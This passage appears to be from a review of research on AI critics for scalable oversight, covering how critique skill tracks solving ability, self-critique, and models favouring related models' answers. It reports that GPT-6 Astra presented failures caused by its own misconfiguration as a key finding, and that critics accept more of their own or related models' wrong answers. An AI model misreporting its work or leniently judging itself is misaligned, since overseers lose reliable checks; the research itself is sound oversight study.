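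In the rubric study, a model's generation mattered more than its size. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, scored 51.6 on research reports, while Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026, scored 88.1 with almost the same number of parameters. The gap between them on coding was 10 points. Recent models from different developers score similarly on reports but differ more on coding, where gpt-oss-120B trails GPT-5.4 by 12 points.

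Part of that gap on coding may come from the prompt. Peng and colleagues tested a stricter prompt, which required explicit and complete evidence, on a fifth of the benchmark. It raised coding scores by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for gpt-oss-120B, more than either family gained from its larger models. But it lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2 points. Small critics may also have more to gain from training for this kind of work. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains critics with as few as 4 billion parameters to guide much larger coding agents.

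## How critique skill tracks the ability to solve

Developers routinely publish how well their models solve problems, but seldom how well they find errors. If critique ability depended only on solving ability, the published results would make it easy to choose a critic. But critics would then be less useful for scalable oversight, because a critic that can only judge problems it can solve is little help in checking a more capable model's work.

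In most comparisons, the model that is better at solving problems is also the better critic. But the link is weaker on very easy and very hard problems, and some models that solve problems well are poor critics.

### Solving, judging and correcting in 2024

Lin and colleagues compared solving and critique directly in their CriticBench. They took questions from 15 existing datasets and collected answers from eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama-2 and three sizes of Vicuna, an early open-weight chat model. They labelled 3,825 answers as right or wrong, using the answer keys, GPT-4 and a manual review of disagreements. Fifteen general models then answered the questions themselves, judged the collected answers and tried to correct them. Two models trained specifically as critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, only judged the answers.

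The table shows results for some of the general models when the prompt included worked examples. The solving and correcting scores are accuracy, and the judging scores are ordinary F1.

| Model | Solving | Judging | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 51.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.4 | 64.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.5 | 52.5 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.4 | 55.7 | 42.6 |
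| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 45.2 | 25.8 | 45.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39.4 | 32.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 |

Lin and colleagues describe the relation between solving and judging as linear, with the two rising at almost the same rate. Across the 15 general models, the correlation is about 0.80, but it falls to about 0.67 without GPT-4. The clearest exception is Phi-2, which solved nearly as many questions as Mistral-7B but scored less than half as high on judging. Lin and colleagues suggest that Phi-2's training, which relied heavily on textbook-style material, developed reasoning and knowledge but not critique.

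Their averages suggest that correcting rises with solving about as regularly as judging does, but only about half as fast. This differs slightly from their own statement that correcting follows solving less closely. Correcting probably rises more slowly because 48.4% of the collected answers were already right, so a model that changed nothing would score 48.4%. Eleven of the 15 models scored lower than that, which means they spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones.

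Training after pretraining could change judging substantially while hardly changing solving. The chat version of Llama-2-70B scored 4 points lower than the base model on solving but 7 points higher on judging. The instruction-tuned Mixtral scored slightly higher than its base model on solving but 10 points lower on judging. The prompt also affected judging scores. Vicuna-13B scored 46 with worked examples but only 12 when it had no examples and had to write an analysis first. With that second prompt, it flagged only 4.8% of the answers as wrong, although more than half were. A judging score therefore depends partly on how readily a model flags answers as wrong, which has little to do with how well it solves problems.

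The results also varied by field, though GPT-4 led in all of them. In mathematics and code, the models scored higher at judging than at solving. On algorithmic tasks, such as counting the objects in a list, they scored lower at judging, and their judging was also weak on symbolic puzzles about dates, tables and coloured objects. Lin and colleagues conclude that models judge logic better than detail. They may be right, but they compare F1 scores for judging with accuracy for solving, and F1 tends to be higher in fields where more of the answers are wrong.

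Average scores can be closely linked even when results differ on particular questions. Each model correctly judged answers to many questions that it could neither solve nor correct. Guessing must explain some of these, since a verdict has only two options. More surprisingly, models sometimes solved a question and corrected the given answer, yet misjudged whether that answer was right. Solving, judging and correcting overlapped more in larger models.

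### How difficulty changes the link

Zhou and colleagues asked in 2025 whether the link between critique skill and solving ability is the same for easy and hard problems. They had 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, both write solutions and critique them. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and its solving ability was the share of correct attempts. A problem's difficulty score was the average of that share over all 15 models, so a lower score means a harder problem.

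Each model then judged answers from every model, including itself. For each problem, the team chose eight answers from each model, half of them correct where possible, and scored the judgments by balanced accuracy. Across all problems, judging accuracy rose strongly with solving accuracy, and the relationship was nearly linear except in language reasoning. The pattern changed when the team separated the problems by difficulty.

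| Problems | Average share solved | How judging changes as the critic's solving improves |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | In mathematics it rises at first, then levels off near 65%. In the other fields it stays flat. |
| Medium | 40–50% | It rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9. |
| Easy | 80–90% | It rises steadily until the critic solves about 90%, then steeply. |

On mathematics problems that models solved 20–30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as critics. Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong critics are unnecessary on hard problems because they do no better than weaker ones. This advice only holds for critics like the 15 models they tested. They defined hard problems as those the same models usually failed, so none of the critics was very good at solving them. A newer model that solved nearly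 all of them might judge them much better. Zhou and colleagues themselves attribute the plateau in accuracy to critics not being able to solve the problems well enough to judge reliably.

The steep rise on easy problems occurs at least partly because solving scores can't go above 100%, so they stop distinguishing between critics whose judging scores still differ. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies as judges differed by about 10 points. A model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

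The difficulty measure requires known answers, which are missing when a critic is most needed. Zhou and colleagues therefore also estimated difficulty by how much eight answers from the small Qwen2.5-3B model disagreed with one another, and they found the same patterns.

### Critics that solve the problem themselves

Critics accepted more of the correct work as problems became easier, but their catch rates showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject correct work when their own answer is wrong.

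In one example, GPT-4o, acting as the critic, rejected a correct solution from Qwen2.5-3B after working out a wrong answer of its own. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob has six balls to choose from, and two are the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. GPT-4o's answer was 1/5.

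To see how common this was, the team had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's critiques. On hard problems, 39.1% of the critiques that rejected correct work contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Such mistakes are therefore a major cause of wrong rejections, though the rest must have other causes or contain mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

The formula given earlier for a critic that only compares answers also explains why critics did worse than guessing on the hardest language-reasoning problems. In that formula, balanced accuracy is 50% + (p − w) ÷ 2, where p is the chance that the critic finds the right answer and w is the chance that it makes the same mistake as the author. Suppose a question has three options and the critic always chooses a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer, so p is 0. If both wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, it agrees with a wrong answer half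 the time, so w is 50% and balanced accuracy is 25%. Balanced accuracy would be about 44% with ten options and close to 50% with open-ended answers. This fits the results, since critics fell below 50% only in the field that includes three-option questions.

The formula also implies that such a critic's balanced accuracy can't be lower than p, since w can't be larger than 1 − p. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the medium mathematics problems but judged them with a balanced accuracy of only about 75%. These figures are approximate, but they suggest that it would have done at least as well by ignoring the author's reasoning and comparing its own final answer with the author's. Reading a plausible but wrong solution may have led it to abandon the right answer.

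When Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before giving a verdict, they caught more errors on easier problems than on harder ones, which critics that didn't reason at length had not done consistently. They still rejected more correct work as problems became harder.

### Stronger authors make errors that are harder to catch

A critic's score also depends heavily on which model wrote the solution. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems that each solution-writing model had got wrong at least once, so differences in the problems can't explain the drop. The drop appeared in all three fields and with nearly all the critics, including those that reasoned at length. In mathematics, it also appeared with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 critic and with two other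 prompts.

Weaker models make more obvious mistakes when solving problems. One problem asks for the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. A critic can reject this without working out the right answer, 13/18. Zhou and colleagues found that such contradictions, along with basic calculation errors and missing final answers, were rarer in solutions from stronger models. Strong models more often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

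Two other factors may exaggerate the fall from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and related models may miss the same errors. Some reference answers may also be wrong. A strong model's recorded errors would then include a larger share of correct answers, and a critic that accepted those answers would be wrongly marked down.

The fall in the catch rate makes checking much less useful. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of correct answers, and we keep only the answers it accepts. If the author is right half the time and the critic catches 68% of its errors, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 74%. If the author is right 80% of the time and the critic catches 17% of its errors, the share rises only from 80% to 81%, though the stronger author is still the better source of answers.

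If author models improve faster than critic models, a check that once removed most errors could come to remove few. The overall error rate might keep falling, which would make the change easy to miss. The remaining errors would be the well-argued ones that a human reader is least likely to notice.

Zhou and colleagues' results on filtering solutions with a critic fit this pattern. With GPT-4o as the critic, filtering helped weak and mid-level solvers most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, it reduced Gemma-2-27B's lead over Gemma-2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. With strong solvers, GPT-4o had little advantage as a critic over the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, and neither critic produced gains of more than about 10 points.

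### What more pretraining does

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether models get better at filtering their own answers as pretraining compute increases. They used only base models, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, to avoid the effects of later training. Each model answered every question 128 times, scored its answers, and kept those with good scores.

The team calls the resulting rise in accuracy the generation-verification gap. This gap is the verifier gain for a model that filters its own work, not the difference between how well the model judges and how well it solves. A growing gap therefore doesn't mean that judging is improving faster than solving.

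The size of the gap depends on how much room there is to improve, so Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap:

relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) ÷ (100% − accuracy before)

The relative gap is the accuracy gained by filtering, divided by the error rate before filtering. It is calculated for each question and then averaged. If filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 25%. If a stronger model goes from 90% to 94%, its gap is only 4 points, but its relative gap is 40%.

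On grade-school and competition mathematics, the relative gap (the share of their errors that models removed) grew steadily with pretraining computation when models explained their judgement and gave a score from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of the computation. The plain gap (the number of errors removed per hundred answers) showed no such trend.

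The method of judging also mattered. When the team used the probability a model assigned to the word "Correct", even some middle-sized models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen-1.5-32B, gained nothing. The smallest models gained nothing with nearly every method, although they solved some of the problems. Song and colleagues think these models lacked the minimum ability to reason and follow instructions.

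Song and colleagues also paired different models as author and critic. The gain was larger with stronger critics and smaller with stronger authors. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results, although Song and colleagues used base models and scored differently.

### Solvers that judge badly

*AudioProcessBench*, from June 2026, has 3,872 chains of reasoning about sound recordings. Models that answered the questions well usually judged the reasoning well too. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was an exception, relatively good at answering but poor at judging. Two small Gemma models were better critics than Qwen, although they answered less well. The table gives the overall critic scores with and without worked examples in the prompt.

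| Critic | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.9 | 64.3 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 63.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 62.7 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 50.5 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 49.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.1 | 41.1 |
| Random guessing | 37.2 | 37.2 |

Part of the mismatch comes from the prompt. Without examples, Gemma-4-E4B scored lower than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so its advantage came from using the examples to learn how to apply the benchmark's standards. Gemma-3n-E4B still led without examples, but by less. The overall score also includes how well the critic's judgements help choose among several answers, so it doesn't measure error-finding alone.

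*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) gives a sharper contrast between solving and judging. It tested gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning on solutions to linear equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The usual first step is to subtract 2x from both sides. An unusual but valid solution might first double both sides, giving 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. A program generated the solutions and checked every step exactly, so the labels are hard to dispute.

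| | gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions by the usual route, accepted | 98.3% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Valid solutions by an unusual route, accepted | 24.4% | 16.1% | 14.7% |
| First-error task on all unusual solutions, right | 24.1% | 14.4% | 19.8% |

The models wrongly rejected between 75.6% and 85.3% of the valid but unusual solutions. gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-14B caught just over 70% of the flawed unusual solutions, so their balanced accuracies were about 48% and 44%, worse than guessing. These models can solve far harder problems, so the cause is probably not a lack of solving ability. Qwen3-14B confirmed that the final answer was right in 90.3% of the valid unusual solutions but accepted the steps in only 16.1%.

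A careful critic could hesitate over two of the six kinds of unusual route, which involve squaring both sides or multiplying by an expression containing x. These steps can introduce false roots, though the generated solutions include checks for them. Even if the critics rejected every solution of those two kinds, they must also have rejected roughly 63% to 78% of the others, assuming all six kinds were equally common. The others use only harmless steps such as doubling both sides.

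When Mazdarani and Toxtli took a majority vote of seven sampled responses on each question, gpt-oss-20B reported no wrong step in 95.8% of the valid unusual solutions but called only 18.6% of them valid. These answers contradict each other, so the model may have rejected some solutions because it misinterpreted the questions or the output format, rather than because it judged a particular step to be wrong.

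Fine-tuning the models as critics had uneven effects. After training on explanations that Gemini had improved, gpt-oss-20B accepted 94.7% of the valid unusual solutions and still caught about 68% of the flawed ones. The same method mostly made Qwen3-14B more lenient. It accepted 85.6% of the valid solutions, but the share of flawed ones it caught fell from 71% to 20%.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

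Factual knowledge allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can control exactly what a model has seen. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open-weight models on plain statements of these facts. During training, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a suggested cure was right.

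A model can judge an answer that it could not have given. All the models tested learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

The reverse also happened. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training text with a new one, the models gave the new answer when asked but also continued to confirm the old one. Any critic whose knowledge is partly out of date could likewise accept a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly.

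GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real facts. For some past share prices and basketball scores, they were better at telling a right figure from a wrong one than at supplying the figure. A model can recognise single facts like these from memory, so the results are much weaker evidence about mathematics or code, where the critic has to work out whether an unfamiliar argument holds.

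### High agreement from weak solvers

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* reports what looks like the widest separation between solving and judging. Eight models wrote mathematics questions for one another, answered them, and criticised the answers. GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning, then decided which answers were correct and whether it agreed with the critiques.

| Model | Answers correct | Agreement on critiques | F1 on critiques |
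|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 98.9% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 88.3% | 93.8% |
| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 92.4% | 96.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

The paper concludes that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them, even for weak models. By these figures, GPT-3.5 is a better critic than GPT-5.2, which is hard to believe. The F1 scores help explain this result.

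Agreement counts every critique where critic and referee give the same verdict, whether "correct" or "incorrect", while F1 counts only one of these two kinds of match as a success. If every match were of that kind, an agreement rate of A would give an F1 of exactly 2A ÷ (1 + A). For GPT-3.5, an agreement of 95.3% would give an F1 of 97.6%, the reported score. The formula fits the other seven models to within about 0.1 percentage points. Allowing for rounding, matches of the other kind make up at most about 6% of any model's critiques.

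A critic that always gave the more common verdict would therefore have scored about as well as these models, or better, so the agreement rates can't show that a critic tells right answers from wrong ones. In the main experiment, critics called about a third of the answers incorrect, so a figure covering all their verdicts should include many agreements that an answer was right and many that it was wrong. The agreement rates most likely cover only critiques that allege an error. If so, they show that most of the alleged errors were real, but not how many errors the critics missed.

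The solving and judging figures also come from different questions. In the main part of the experiment, each critic judged answers to questions it had written. It could compare them with its own answer, which had already survived criticism from every other model. GPT-3.5 wrote an acceptable question on only 8 of the 44 topics. Its low solving score comes from answering other models' questions, many of which were much harder.

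Using a model as the referee adds further uncertainty. GPT-5.4 was a strong but far from perfect critic on Hard2Verify, even with its best prompt, and here it had to assess both the answers and the critiques. If it and a critic miss the same error, the shared mistake counts as agreement. It may also accept a mistaken critique that is stated confidently.

The same experiment contains evidence that the critics missed errors. The team took answers that no critic had successfully challenged and compared pairs that responded to the same question. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 judged 4.2% of the pairs contradictory, and the share was between 14.5% and 18.3% when one of the answers came from GPT-3.5. There were almost no contradictions among the four strongest models, which could mean that few errors survived or that the models made the same ones.

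*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* offers a looser but more believable measure. The models' ranking as answerers correlated at 0.69 with their ranking as "benchmarkers", a role that combines writing hard questions with finding errors in the answers. Llama 4 Maverick ranked higher as an answerer, and GPT-4o ranked higher as a benchmarker. This is modest evidence because there were only eight models and the benchmarker score mixes two skills, but it fits the partial link between solving and judging that most of the other studies found.

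## Judging one's own work and the work of related models

Most benchmarks give each critic a single score, averaged over all the models whose work it judged, and this can hide a large weakness. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of flawed solutions from four models. One critic catches 60% of each model's errors. Another critic, itself one of the four, catches 75% of the other models' errors but only 15% of its own. Both average 60%, but the second would be of little use for checking its own answers.

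The results so far don't show how common it is for models to judge their own work poorly. PaLM-2 models of every size were poor judges of their own code. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of its own errors than of other models' errors. In both cases, the errors may just have been harder to spot. Lu and colleagues studied this with many more models.

### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues had 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, both write responses and judge them. Three of the nine tasks were computer-generated: Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The others covered school and competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science, and exam questions in the sciences and social sciences. The critic read the problem and the response, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The prompt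 always presented the response as a student's answer, so a model wasn't told when it was judging its own work.

The team averaged each critic's results separately for its own answers, answers by other models in its family, and answers by other families. Their main measure was verifier gain, the rise in the share of correct answers after filtering. If a is the share of the author's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the critic accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

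verifier gain = a × t ÷ (a × t + (1 − a) × f) − a

| Author's answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 82% | 82% | 22 points |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 70% | 69% | 9 points |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 85% | 93% | 3 points |

In the first row, the critic accepts 54 of 60 right answers and 12 of 40 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% of all answers. Accepting twice as many wrong answers cuts this gain from 22 points to 9. A critic's accuracy can rise while its usefulness falls. The last row has the most accurate verdicts but the smallest gain, because a strong author leaves few errors to remove.

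The formula assumes that the author keeps trying, with no limit on attempts, until the critic accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues checked it against real retries, using 12 models in all 144 pairings of author and critic. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so much better when the author had up to ten attempts than when it had three.

### Larger critics are more accurate but often more lenient towards relatives

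The main comparison used 21 post-trained models from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Larger critics gave more accurate verdicts and rejected fewer right answers, but they often accepted more wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family. Across all 21 models, the better a critic was at solving problems, the more wrong answers it accepted from itself and its family. This trend was slightly reversed for answers from other families.

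Gains were smallest when models judged their own work and largest when they judged the work of models from other families. Better solvers gained no more than weaker ones from judging their own work, slightly more from judging related models, and clearly more from judging other families.

Training models to reason strengthened this pattern. Lu and colleagues compared the base models of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with versions given further training. That training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, the trained versions rejected fewer of their own right answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-critique. The trained Qwen3 models also gained less from judging one another. In both families, the trained versions gained more than the base models from judging unrelated models, and the increase was larger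 for Qwen3.

### How much of this comes from kinship

Lu and colleagues conclude that critics are biased towards solutions that resemble their own reasoning, but differences in solver strength explain part of the pattern. Qwen3 models were among the best solvers in the test, so a Qwen3 critic has more errors to remove from Llama3's answers than from its own. Those errors are probably also easier to catch, since Zhou and colleagues found that stronger solvers' mistakes are less obvious. A model could therefore accept a larger share of its own remaining errors as it improves, without favoring its own work.

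The results within families are better evidence of a kinship effect. Because Lu and colleagues left self-critique out of the family average, the largest critic in a family judged only smaller relatives and the smallest judged only larger ones. If only the strength of the answering models mattered, larger critics should have accepted fewer of their relatives' wrong answers, but in the DeepSeek family they accepted more. The trend was not consistent across families, but where larger critics did accept more, the strength of the answering models can't explain it.

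A fairer test would give the same answers to critics that are equally good at solving the problems, some from the same family as the model that wrote the answers and some from other families. The 144 pairings probably include a few suitable comparisons, but the published results average over the models that wrote the answers.

The family labels are also imperfect. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained with the help of its R1 reasoning model, yet Lu and colleagues count them as unrelated to Qwen2.5. Some pairs counted as unrelated are therefore fairly closely related, so the measured advantage of unrelated critics is probably too small.

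Even without a preference for its own work, a model could miss more mistakes in that work, or in a related model's, than an unrelated critic would. A critic that checks an answer by solving the problem again will accept any mistake it repeats. A model is more likely to repeat its own mistake than an unrelated model is to make it independently, and the likelihood for a related model is probably somewhere in between.

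Other explanations are possible. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews several for the finding that models rate their own text highly. Their text may be better, although the preference persists in studies that account for quality. Models may also favor familiar text or recognize their own. Or they may rate a certain style highly and also write in it. Quality can't explain why a critic accepts a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but the other explanations might.

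### Models that already check themselves

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why strong reasoning models gain so little from self-critique: they have already checked their work while solving the problem. The team searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's.

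This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A single "wait" counts as a check, even if the model then repeats the same calculation, and longer outputs have more chances to contain one. The study also compares only two newer families with two older ones, and these differ in many other ways, including how many errors their outputs contain.

Running a model such as Qwen3 with and without its long reasoning could test Lu and colleagues' claim. If they are right, switching off the reasoning should lower the model's solving accuracy and make a separate round of self-critique more useful. The gain from self-critique would have to increase by more than the lower accuracy alone would explain.

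Another test would be to give the same answers to an unrelated critic of similar ability. Self-checking should leave few easy errors for any critic to find, so the unrelated critic should gain little too. If it gained much more, the more likely cause would be blind spots that the model that wrote the answers has and the other critic lacks, though both causes may contribute.

The small gains seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' earlier report that self-critique improves with pretraining computation. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the older models in that study, but the measure matters at least as much. In the earlier study, the share of errors removed grew steadily, but the number removed per hundred answers, which is closer to verifier gain, did not. Song and colleagues also limited each answer to 512 tokens, which left a model little room to check itself while solving,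 whereas the newer study allowed 8,192. The measure doesn't explain everything, because Lu and colleagues also found that further training made models accept a larger share of their own wrong answers, which a study of base models could not have detected.

Self-critique produced little improvement on any of the nine tasks, but all critics did relatively well on Sudoku, 3SAT and mathematics. A critic can check a completed Sudoku just by looking for repeated numbers in the rows, columns and boxes, while checking an answer about social science takes roughly the same knowledge as answering the question.

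### Measuring how alike two models are

Family is only a rough guide to how similar two models are, so Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly. They turned each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and calculated the average similarity between two models' solutions to the same problems. Among 12 of the models, critics accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell significantly as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a strong trend.

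The team repeated the analysis using the probability that the critic assigned to the author's text and got similar results. Neither analysis controls for the author's accuracy. Two strong models may write similar solutions because both usually find the right method, and a strong author's solutions leave less room for improvement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did account for accuracy. They measured similarity by whether two models choose the same answers to multiple-choice questions more often than their accuracy would lead us to expect:

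similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right 36% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option about 5% of the time, so they would agree on about 41% of questions by chance. If they choose the same option on 70% of the questions, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.41) ÷ 0.59, or about 0.49. Zero means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, rather than just its top choice.

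Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge, and similarity tended to matter more for small judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%).

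These scores count every answer the judge accepted, right or wrong. A judge that has the same factual knowledge as the model that wrote the answers will accept more of that model's right answers, so some of the extra credit may be deserved. The Qwen example is harder to justify because the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes.

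### Stronger models share more mistakes

If unrelated critics help because they make different mistakes, the benefit depends on models staying different. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The similarity measure corrects for the agreement that comes from being right more often, so the rise means that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. The pattern was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

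So a critic from another developer may become less independent as models improve. Shared mistakes would also weaken a panel of critics, since a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the panel makes. However, the evidence comes from old models answering multiple-choice questions. Two models may reach the same wrong answer through different reasoning, and one might still detect the flaw in the other's written argument.

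Newer models may have the same problem. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports tests of AI agents on tasks governed by company policies. When models from two developers failed the same task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data for AI development, so it has an interest in finding gaps that more data could fill.

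### Adding a reviewer from another developer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether it is better to have the same model review work twice or to use a different model for the second review. (This is not the Song who was first author on *Mind the Gap*.) The test used ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

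In a single review, GPT-5.4 had an ordinary F1 of 32.3 and Claude had 28.6 when it saw only the finished work in a new conversation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0, or 27.0 when it saw the work without the original request, so being unrelated to the author did not make up for being a weaker model. Asking Claude to review its work a second time in the same conversation lowered its score to 21.7, the only result significantly different from that of the fresh Claude review.

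One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64. On the 29 pieces that had a second GPT-5.4 review, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, but the difference was not significant. Most of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

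The two models did find partly different errors. Two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while reviews by Claude and another developer's model shared 37–46%. Claude scored highest on its own programs (40.7, against 37.2 for GPT-5.4), but all the outside reviewers beat it on the tutorials, where GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 and Claude 24.5. Song did not test whether these differences between kinds of work were statistically significant.

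About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms reflected what the reviewer had or hadn't learned in training. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in Claude's work did not exist. Song identified these cases by keywords, so the count is approximate.

A more basic limitation of the study as a test of self-critique is that Claude planted the errors on purpose, in separate sessions. Mistakes it had made without noticing should be harder for it to find in its own work. The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage. The work was in Korean, and a program matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three rounds of reviews, and the main comparison used the best round.

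Song's results give some support for using two different reviewers when both are strong. They don't show that the two reviewers miss errors independently, because the mixed pair found fewer errors than two independent reviewers with the same individual catch rates would have. Presumably some errors were hard for both.

### Judging one's own work when there is no single right answer

Most of these experiments concern whether an answer is right. Much professional work has no single right answer, so a model reviewing its own work has to judge whether the work is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves. None met Epoch's standard for its employees.

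Substandard work is less of a problem if the model can tell that it falls short. In one case from an earlier round of tests, a model did not recognize that the work was below the standard.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a research task in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 put too much information into a chart, although it had seen many examples of Epoch's style. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. A model that can't recognise clutter or a faulty experiment may produce such work and also approve of it.

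These examples don't show whether a model would choose its own work over a better human version, or why. To find out, researchers could have each model compare the human work with its own output and with another model's. If it preferred both models' weaker work to the human version, the likely cause would be poor judgement or a taste that the models share, so using a critic from another developer might not help. If it preferred only its own work, favoritism would be more likely.

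## Models trained as critics compared with general models

Training a model to criticise nearly always improves its critiques. Someone choosing a critic will learn more from comparing trained critics with the general models available at the time. The best small trained critics of 2025 beat much larger models that answer briefly, but they had little or no lead over reasoning models of their own size. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, had already scored higher than these critics.

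### The first trained critics

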